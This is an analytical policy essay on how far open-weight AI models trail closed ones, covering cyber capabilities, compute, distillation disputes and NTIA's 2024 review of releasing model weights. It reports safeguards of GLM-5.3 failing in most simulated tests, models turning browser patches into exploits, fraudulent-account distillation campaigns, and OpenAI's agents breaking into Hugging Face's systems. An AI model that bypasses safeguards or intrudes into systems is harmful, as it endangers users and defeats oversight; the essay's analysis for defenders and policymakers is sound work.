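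An older estimate is also in this range. In *Import AI 452*, an account of an issue of Clark's newsletter, 4o4-ai reports that Lyptus found GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, to be 5.7 months behind closed models. Raschka's December figures for newer open-weight models measure the lag in general ability, so they can't be used as estimates of the cyber lag.

### The preparation window

The lag gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can download a similar model, but only if closed developers give defenders access first. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project uncovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in defending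 restricted release. They consider the head start over, because GLM-5.3 is also good at building complete attacks and its safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Defenders had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

Those five months helped only defenders who could use the closed model, or whose software suppliers could. According to CNA, Z.ai argued that advanced tools should also reach small security teams and developers of open-source software. Companies outside such programmes may also find that closed models block their work. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain less about models that openly refuse security work than about models that quietly become worse at it. Their company, Hacktron, sells security testing and tries out open-weight models partly to avoid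 depending on closed ones.

Defenders also need time to install repairs. If a software company got access a month after the announcement and spent two months finding and repairing flaws, its customers would have had less than two months to install the updates. The 10,000 vulnerabilities are flaws that were found, but users are protected only once the repairs are installed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview, which suggests that defenders were using the time but also had a growing number of repairs to make.

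Publishing a security fix can put users who have not yet installed it at risk. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The model did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The risk from such flaws depends on the delay between a fix becoming public and users installing it, and a longer lag between open and closed models would not shorten that delay.

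In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting the best closed models no longer achieved much. He agreed with the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments could no longer keep these capabilities out of attackers' hands. But people who support restriction as a way to give defenders time already accept that the capabilities will spread. A delay of a few months has some value if anyone can use it, and it makes the restriction worthwhile if it is long enough to repair important software.

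### How much harm the window prevented

Lambert (2026) raises a different objection in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He had argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. He thought GLM-5.3 had by then reached the same threshold, and there was little public evidence of serious new harm more than a month after its weights were released.

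That comparison leaves out the time defenders had to prepare. Project Glasswing's members had been looking for flaws for almost five months when GLM-5.3 arrived, and an open release in April would have given them no such head start. The quiet weeks after August could equally mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the preparation worked.

Lambert became less confident in his argument after what he calls "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks, but he still largely stood by it at the end of the month. He said he was nervous about it and no cyber expert. He pointed out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit must still get people to visit a malicious website. He also took the reported strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures don't show how many flaws attackers found with open-weight models,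 so they don't establish how much harm GLM-5.3 caused.

### Using past lags to predict the next one

AISI's caution about prediction is reasonable because it matched open-weight models with closed models that predate the larger jumps of April. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on Epoch AI's analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models had kept following that trend about four months behind, they would have needed roughly eleven months to reach Mythos Preview.

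Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to the date of Mythos Preview gives a forecast of an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November 2026. GLM-5.3 arrived in late August. Fasano and colleagues and Lambert disagree about the danger, but both treat GLM-5.3 as that equivalent. One reading of Epoch AI's index suggests it was still slightly behind Mythos Preview. In that case, no equivalent had arrived by mid-October, which is still consistent with the forecast because the period runs to early November. The forecast held up reasonably well, though this is only one case.

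The same case shows why defenders shouldn't count on the upper end of a forecast. According to CNA, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and said that both use the same base model and the new cyber skills came from further training. Defenders watching for a larger model would have had no warning.

### Open-weight models in defence

Open-weight models can help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Defenders can run an open-weight model on private code without sending the code to another company, and the low prices that AISI found also apply when they check their own software.

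Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls Delangue's argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot, so cheap access to the same model helps the gang sooner, even if the hospital eventually benefits as much.

Whether a defender benefits from a later open release depends on who already has access to the closed model. A small security team that closed developers won't give access to gets its first strong tool on the same day attackers do, when the weights are released, so a delay gives it no time to practice. The team can still benefit if the companies that make its browser and operating system have access and use the delay to fix their products' vulnerabilities, though it benefits much less if it maintains its own software.

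## What makes the lag longer or shorter

Open-weight models trail closed ones probably mainly because the leading closed developers have far more computing power. Open developers make up part of the difference by copying methods and training on the outputs of other companies' models. Decisions about what to release also change the measured lag, even when nobody's models have become better or worse.

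### Computing power

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the lag show similar differences between individual models.

| Model | Release | Access | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
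| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | open-weight | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open-weight | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open-weight | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

By these figures, OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, and GPT-5 scored two points higher. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. More compute doesn't guarantee a higher score. If the Grok 4 estimate is right, xAI used 86 times as much compute as Moonshot, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

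The compute needed to reach a given score keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and prepare better data. Open developers who start later can use these improvements from the beginning, so they need less compute to match an earlier closed model. DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched GPT-4's index score 14 months later with about a twentieth of the compute. If that pair is typical, the compute needed for a fixed score falls about fourteenfold a year.

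Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, and a leader used R times as much compute for a model as its follower can afford. The follower can match that model after

L = ln R / ln k years.

Meanwhile, the leader applies the same improved methods to a larger budget and moves ahead. If R and k stay the same, L does too, so open-weight models can improve quickly for years without getting any closer. With k at 14, doubling R would add about three months to the lag.

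The formula predicts that Kimi K2.5 would take about eleven months to match GPT-5, but it came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six. OpenAI may have used less compute than Epoch AI estimates, or Moonshot may have gained from distillation or from tuning for public benchmarks. Reasoning is another likely explanation, because Epoch AI thinks it reduces the compute needed much more than most innovations do, and developers were still learning to use it in 2025.

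Larger training runs explain little of the recent progress in open-weight models. From May 2025 to January 2026, the leading Chinese models in Epoch AI's data took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a sixth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. The best score still rose by six points over that period.

### How quickly methods spread

A follower gains a lot just from learning that something can be done. RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure model from a small academic team, came fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although the team knew only the outline of the design. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

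But closed developers can also learn from the papers that come with open-weight models. And copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy a rival's method.

Even a developer who understood a new method immediately would need time to use it. Epoch AI gives the example of a training run that takes three months. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* says a lab can be "months behind" because it must wait for access and then complete another training cycle, even if it is no worse at research. The delay can be shorter when a developer only trains an existing model further, as Z.ai did in the two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

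### How distillation works and how much it saves

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original 2015 technique, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its possible outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal enough information for this. Competitors instead collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do the same with their own models to make cheaper versions.

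A developer who distils another developer's model gets the results of training that someone else paid for. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes model development as a cycle in which each round of training produces better examples for the next. Distillation can let a developer skip some of those rounds.

Training on only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output was enough to turn versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 into reasoning models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94% on the MATH benchmark and 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA Diamond, not far above guessing. Skill at competition mathematics evidently transfers to a small model much more easily than knowledge of science.

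Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary just as much. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach the same MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more, but for GPQA Diamond by only a few times. Epoch AI also looked at Olmo 3, a model from the American institute Ai2, which beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI's overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation makes training several times more efficient but doesn't fully make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

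Reinforcement learning limits how much a student model can gain from distillation. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from what worked. It has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student's ability depends partly on the compute available to train it.

Nobody appears to have measured how many months distillation saves. Epoch AI gives its estimate in compute, and Interconnects doubts that the effect would be easy to measure in time. Any conversion would be uncertain. By the formula above, a threefold saving in compute equals five months if compute needs fall fourteenfold a year, and a full year if they fall threefold. The fourteenfold rate may itself include gains from distillation, which would make the calculation partly circular. The cleanest test would be to train the same model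 with and without the teacher's outputs, but no such comparison for a leading model seems to be public.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's progress rested on "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

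Interconnects considers DeepSeek's share too small to have affected its next model. The other two companies could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve the later stages of training considerably. But training a model on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes it worse, and Interconnects doesn't consider this kind of distillation crucial to these companies' results.

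Anthropic disagrees, saying the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its published evidence, such as network addresses and account data, concerns who sent the requests and doesn't show how much the models improved as a result. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the answer.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, in a letter seen by Reuters. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

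The White House added its own accusation on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day (Hamit 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded" (Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*).

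Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied with a joke that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reported that researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence. The gap between the releases may have been closer to five weeks, because SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Fable first came out around 9 June. Five weeks is still too short to train a new frontier model from scratch, but it could be long enough to use Fable's answers in the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models.

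Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Claude's outputs were in the training data, but such text also circulates on the web, and a model's name for itself is weak evidence of where its skills came from. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained export-controlled Nvidia servers. If it had, some of Kimi K3's improvement may have come from extra compute.

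OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the activity began on 1 July and reached up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but was unsure about the rest. Kimi K3 launched before that peak, so those requests can't explain its abilities at launch. Even at Interconnects' upper figure of 25,000 tokens each, they would have produced only 0.4 billion tokens, a tenth of the amount used to distil R1.

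China's Ministry of Commerce had already called the American claims groundless on 9 September. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Interconnects also describes the practice as very common. How common distillation is matters to whether it is legitimate, but doesn't show how much it shortened the lag.

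### Closed models that stay private

The lag is measured between public releases, so it can differ from the gap in what developers are able to build. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4's release, and so more than 23 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. To compare the developers' skill, one would subtract from those 23 months the time Meta took to release Llama after training it.

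A closed model's developer can shorten the lag by delaying the model's release, even if no model's capabilities change. In the invented series from the first section, open-weight model Q came out on 1 February, five months after closed model C. Q's lag would have been three months if C's developer had held C back until 1 November, and one month if C had never come out.

The measured lag depends on whether the closed frontier includes restricted models, which most people can't use. By SemiAnalysis's dates, Fable came out about two months after the restricted Mythos Preview. The lag for an open-weight model that matched this level could therefore be about two months longer if measured from Mythos Preview than from Fable.

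Withholding a model can also make the real lag longer, because competitors can't distil it without access. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, many people confidently predicted that delayed or limited releases would soon end large-scale Chinese distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview's cyber skills in August, but Fable was publicly available by then, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction.

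### Open developers that stop publishing weights

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without its weights, less than two years after its chief executive had promised to lead with open models. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI. The best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 and was 153 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 20 April. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag that day would have been 74 days, because the first closed models to outscore it had come out on 5 February. Meta's decision therefore roughly doubled the measured lag, though Muse Spark trailed one of those February models by less than 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

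Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others, but this had less effect on the lag. Qwen 3.6 Max Preview came out on the same day as Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower, so publishing its weights would not have shortened the lag. Keeping a model closed lengthens the measured lag only if it would have been the best open-weight model.

Companies also change their strategies on open release. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek as a reason. The day before Muse Spark's release, Epoch AI reported that Meta apparently planned to offer open versions of its next models eventually. Because so few developers are near the frontier, one company's change of strategy can lengthen or shorten the lag by months.

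### Forecasts and how they have done

The main argument for a widening lag is that American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and China's weak chip production limit the supply of chips to Chinese developers. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. It added that the leading companies can run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

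The evidence that the gap is widening is clearer when the gap is measured in points, as on CAISI's chart, than in months, although Ihle's team found a growing lag in months.

In February 2026, Lambert wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that he thought a steady lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely outcome. He acknowledged that he and many other experts had expected the closed developers' greater resources to widen the gap. One explanation he suggested is that performance rises with the logarithm of compute. Each further gain then requires multiplying the budget, so spending ten times as much buys a fairly modest lead.

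CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 fall within Lambert's range, as do Epoch AI's stricter count of six months and its cyber estimate from October. But Lambert was discussing the Artificial Analysis index, on which GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June.

Some evidence suggests the lag will shrink, including AISI's cyber results and SemiAnalysis's finding that catching up takes half as long in each era as in the one before. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much progress now comes after a model's release, through further training or more computation when the model is used. This favours open developers, because anyone can apply such improvements to published weights. Another halving would bring SemiAnalysis's figure to between 2.4 and 3 months, about as long as Epoch AI allows for a single training run. The trend can hardly continue much further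 unless followers start before the leader's model appears or only retrain a model they already have.

In July, the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni predicted that "soon there won't be a gap at all" (NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). Raschka's count still showed a gap in December.

Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year, and small models have roughly kept to that pace since. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 145 on the ECI in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, at least ten months earlier.

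Forecasts can also go wrong by treating the lag, a backward-looking measure, as the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. scaling01 also distinguishes the two. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025. Adding that to GPT-5's release date would have given early November for an open-weight equivalent. Kimi K2.5 came close in late January, and Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to score higher, in April, more than eight months after GPT-5.

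## Policy on releasing model weights

President Biden ordered a review of AI models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, began it in February 2024 with a request for comment, the Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In question 1(b), NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate the time between the deployment of a closed model and that of an open one "of similar performance on relevant tasks". It also asked what this time depended on and how it was likely to change.

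NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions in July 2024 in a report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report contains no estimate of the lag; NTIA wrote only that open models would probably match the behaviour of leading closed ones "within months or years". Epoch AI's one-year estimate did not appear until November, so NTIA had to rely on the comments.

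### What the commenters answered

NTIA quoted eight of the answers in a footnote, and three of them contained numbers. The full footnote is in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA's online version of one chapter.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the lag at around 1.5 years after comparing the benchmark results of the leading open-weight models with those of the best closed ones. The quoted passage does not specify the models or how the lag was counted, and the counting method could account for a good part of the figure. When comments closed on 27 March 2024, the best open-weight models had roughly matched GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, but not yet GPT-4. The lag was almost 16 months, close to the Center's figure, if counted from the release of ChatGPT, and a little over 12 months if counted from the release of GPT-4,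 the first better model.

Unlearn.AI, which builds AI models for clinical trials, compared people's ratings of answers from open and closed models. It estimated that open models of similar quality were in successful use six months to a year after OpenAI's closed ones. It expected a longer lag in fields that need expert knowledge or unusual data.

Stability AI, which publishes open-weight models, argued that the gap was closing. It counted about 28 months from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. It counted only about eight months from GPT-3.5 to Meta's Llama 2-70B, and about ten to Falcon-180B, from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi.

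The 28-month figure is a poor starting point for that trend. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first held back the full model for fear of misuse, but it published the weights in November, so anyone could download GPT-2 itself after nine months. If the series starts at nine months, the later figures of eight and ten show no narrowing. Those two figures also use different standards, because eight months is the time until Llama 2-70B came close to GPT-3.5 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and ten months is the time until Falcon-180B passed it.

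Databricks, which released its open-weight model DBRX on the day the comment period ended, wrote that the main open developers were not far behind closed ones and that the gap might be narrowing. It did not quantify the gap.

The other four commenters doubted that a general or reliable estimate was possible, or suggested a different way to get one. Hugging Face (2024) said that timelines vary with a model's usefulness and cost. The factors it listed included access to training data and possible anti-competitive behaviour by the original developers. EleutherAI thought the lag was hard to predict because open developers depend mainly on funding, which a handful of rich individuals can withdraw. Meta's choice to keep one model closed roughly doubled the measured lag in April 2026, which supports EleutherAI's point about dependence on a few decisions.

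CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended asking developers about their models' performance and release plans, though it recognised that they might not want to answer. Any answers would have provided information about future models, whereas a benchmark comparison shows only how long earlier open models took to catch up with closed ones.

Meta (2024) wrote that no general estimate was possible. But the variables it listed, such as the developer's experience and whether the application is a simple summariser or a complex agent, affect how long a customer needs to put a model to work. They have little to do with how soon an equally capable open model will exist.

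Meta was more confident in its previous answer, claiming that open and closed models were converging and that open ones would match and exceed closed ones. It cited Llama 2 beating GPT-3 on many benchmarks. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in the spring of 2020, about three years before Llama 2, so the comparison shows that an open model had passed an old closed one, but not that open developers caught up quickly.

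In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, which NTIA did not quote in the footnote, Withers (2024) gave reasons why the lag might grow. Withers expected the cost of training a leading model to pass $1 billion within a few years, which several open developers might be unable to afford. The French company Mistral had just kept its Mistral Large model closed after publishing the weights of its earlier flagships. Withers also pointed out that the leading companies had stopped describing how they trained their models, and that publicly available text was no longer enough for the largest training runs. Most of these pressures continued, but open developers still caught up with GPT-4 that spring and with o1 on several tests the following January. Better training methods and distillation, described earlier, help explain why.

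Commenters' estimates may also have reflected the policies they wanted. Stability AI, an open developer, put the recent lag at eight to ten months and said it was shrinking, which suggests that restricting one company's weights would achieve little. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted restrictions, gave the longest estimate of the current lag. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends that the government forecast highly capable AI better and keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Three numerical answers are too few to establish a pattern, but NTIA had good reason not to average them.

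### Why NTIA wanted to measure the lag

NTIA planned to use closed models as an early warning of risks from open-weight ones. If a closed model can guide an untrained person through making a weapon, open-weight models will probably be able to do so later. Testing the closed model can reveal this risk while its developer still controls access to it. NTIA recommended that the government encourage audits of closed models more capable than the best open-weight ones, and require audits where it had the legal power.

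In its *Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to monitor the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. NTIA called this time the "policymaking runway". It is the same as the preparation window defined at the start. NTIA wanted to know how long officials would have to act because a restriction works best before anyone has published weights with the capability.

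Because a warning and a length of time are not enough to decide what to do, NTIA proposed that the government keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. For the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon, evaluators would track what knowledge and materials a person still needed without the model. If the indicators reached their thresholds, the government would consider acting, though not necessarily on weights, since tighter control of dangerous materials might work better.

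Closed models can fail to give early warning of dangerous capabilities, because some may appear in specialised open models that have no closed predecessor. NTIA discussed Evo, a model for working with DNA, RNA and proteins, which met most of the conditions for a dual-use model but had only about 7 billion parameters. Such a model may have no lag to measure, because researchers can publish the weights as soon as they have the results.

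Users can also give an open-weight model skills that the corresponding closed model lacks. Withers warned that a state with its own collection of software exploits could fine-tune a published model on them for cyberattacks. Tests of the closed model would then underestimate what the fine-tuned model could do, and the lag would overstate the time available.

### Marginal risk and the decision not to restrict weights

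NTIA based its decision on marginal risk, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI had recommended in its comment (Stanford HAI, 2024). The institute defined marginal risk as the increase in risk from open release relative to closed models or to existing technologies such as search engines. Meta gave phishing as an example. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and a well-written email does no harm until someone acts on it. Meta concluded that spam filters and secure logins were a better defence than restricting access to models.

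NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater for these large, general models than for smaller models and other technology.
- It comes from models not yet released, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The last condition follows because nobody can recall published weights. A new rule can affect only future models, so the relevant question is what those models would add.

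As long as open-weight models trail the frontier, some closed model is at least as capable as the best open-weight one. If the public can use that closed model, open release adds little new capability, and the extra risk comes mostly from users being able to remove safeguards and avoid monitoring. The added risk is larger if the closed model is available only to selected users, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. Publishing the weights of an equivalent model then gives most people a capability they could not get before, even with safeguards.

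Comparing each model only with those already released can miss a large increase made up of small ones. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the best open-weight score rose from 142 to 146, 148 and then 152 over eleven months. Each release added at most about four points, but together they added ten, more than the average gap between open and closed models at the time. A government that judged each release only against the previous one might approve all of them without considering the total.

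NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to release another, but it did not say how far back to set the baseline.

NTIA concluded from the evidence available in mid-2024 that the marginal risks of open weights were too uncertain to justify restrictions. It wrote that no model, open or closed, yet gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, since attackers already had many free tools and might not bother to switch. It weighed these risks against the benefits of open weights for research, competition and privacy.

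NTIA therefore recommended that the government not restrict the weights "at this time" but keep the option to do so later. It judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it did not conclude that open release was safe.

Part of the argument was that a ban would also stop researchers from collecting evidence. Independent scientists learn a great deal about a model's risks by examining its weights, which they can't do if the developer never publishes them. But evidence gathered after a model's release comes too late to prevent that release. NTIA acknowledged this and planned to test closed models first to get some of the evidence earlier.

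MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with extreme risks from AI, agreed with NTIA about current systems, which it thought probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it wanted the government to set a precedent for stronger systems, under which developers would release weights only when people could be confident that doing so was safe. NTIA instead wanted proof of significant risk before the government intervened, so the two differed mainly over who should have to produce the evidence.

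Deciding which models a restriction would cover was also a practical problem. Biden's order defined the models under review partly by size, as those with at least tens of billions of parameters. Within months, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion, was outperforming the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. Some of the clearest harm came from models well below the threshold, which a rule based on size would have missed. People used these models to generate sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

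Some commenters also argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. NTIA thought a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on what it expresses. This is another reason to test capabilities directly.

### What follows from a short lag

People can cite a short lag to argue for restricting the release of model weights, for leaving it unrestricted, or for preparing for the capabilities that released weights will spread.

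**Restricting release.** If open-weight models match dangerous closed ones within a few months, officials have little time to consider each case and may want a rule in place beforehand. But a short lag doesn't justify restrictions if the models are harmless. The argument for restriction also requires that a particular capability be dangerous enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing a model that has it. And it assumes that the rule will bind whichever developer is about to publish, which for a government depends mainly on where that developer is.

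The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, urged the government not to restrict open models, arguing that restrictions would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without reducing the risk. A short lag between open and closed models seems to support this argument, since if one country keeps a model private, another may soon release an open equivalent.

The relevant measure, however, is how long a foreign developer takes to publish a model as good as the one the government has held back, not the lag between open and closed models. This time could be long even if the open–closed lag is short, for example if every leading open developer is American. It is zero if a foreign developer has already published a better model.

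If the US government had stopped Meta from publishing Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model of July 2024, the French model Mistral Large 2 would still have come out a day later. Mistral Large 2 was nearly as good on GPQA Diamond, so the ban would have delayed the capability by one day if a near-tie counts as a match. If a match must score at least as high on Epoch AI's general index, the delay might have been about five months, until DeepSeek released V3 in December.

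By December 2026, an American ban on open release would have had even less effect. By Raschka's count, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier that month, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If the United States had banned open release for the whole year, the public would not have had Ergo's weights, but the lag would still have been 93 days. If every developer outside the United States had kept its weights private instead, Ergo would have been the leading open-weight model, and the lag would have grown by 84 days to 177.

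These calculations assume that foreign developers would have made the same progress without American weights, which was doubtful in 2024. Withers noted that leading Chinese companies had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models of similar quality. An early American restriction might have slowed them, although a published architecture or method can spread without the weights. But NTIA saw a risk that restrictions could push investment and researchers to countries with looser rules.

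So the case against a national restriction holds only if foreign developers can match the model independently, they will publish their version, and the delay before they do is too short to be useful. NTIA accepted much of this reasoning and wrote that the effect of any restriction would depend in significant part on whether other countries agreed to similar ones. International agreement is therefore important to anyone who favours restrictions, and this reasoning doesn't show that a restriction adopted by many countries would fail.

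Meta went further, arguing that closed models are not inherently safer, since their weights can leak and similar weights will become available anyway, and that policy should focus on responsible deployment of all models. But publishing weights guarantees that they are available, while a leak is only possible. Keeping a model closed can also be worthwhile even if an open equivalent appears later, as long as someone uses the delay.

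**Preparing** was NTIA's own choice, and it works whichever country publishes the weights. A better email filter stops phishing messages written with American and Chinese models alike. But preparation requires enough time, early access or at least early warning for defenders, and a government able to act. NTIA admitted that the US government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

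NTIA published its report nine months after Biden signed his order at the end of October 2023. The review took longer than the four-to-eight-month lag that Epoch AI and CAISI measured in 2026, and it produced only recommendations. If a government waits for a dangerous capability to appear in a closed model before it starts consulting, open-weight models may have the capability before the consultation ends. To avoid this, the government would have to agree on thresholds and responses in advance, as NTIA proposed.

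A longer lag would not settle the dispute. Supporters of restriction could argue that withholding weights would delay the spread of capabilities by years instead of months, and opponents could argue that restriction was not urgent. The two sides disagree mostly about how dangerous the capabilities are and who would obey a rule, which the lag does not measure.

### US policy after 2024

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had led to NTIA's review. In July his administration published an AI Action Plan that came close to another option NTIA had considered, accepting or promoting openness. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It assigned NTIA to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them.

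The plan presented open weights as useful to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and as a source of American influence if other countries adopted them as standards. This argument did not depend on how many months open models trailed closed ones. By this reasoning, a short lag is good news as long as the leading open-weight models are American, but since early 2025 most of them have been Chinese.

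Companies made the release decisions that most affected the lag in 2026. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and Amazon published Ergo.

The government carried out some of the monitoring NTIA had recommended. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after their release. The administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, and its evaluations now include closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones. CAISI tested the closed models' cyber skills with the outer safeguards switched off. An early warning requires this because users of an equivalent open-weight model could remove its safeguards.

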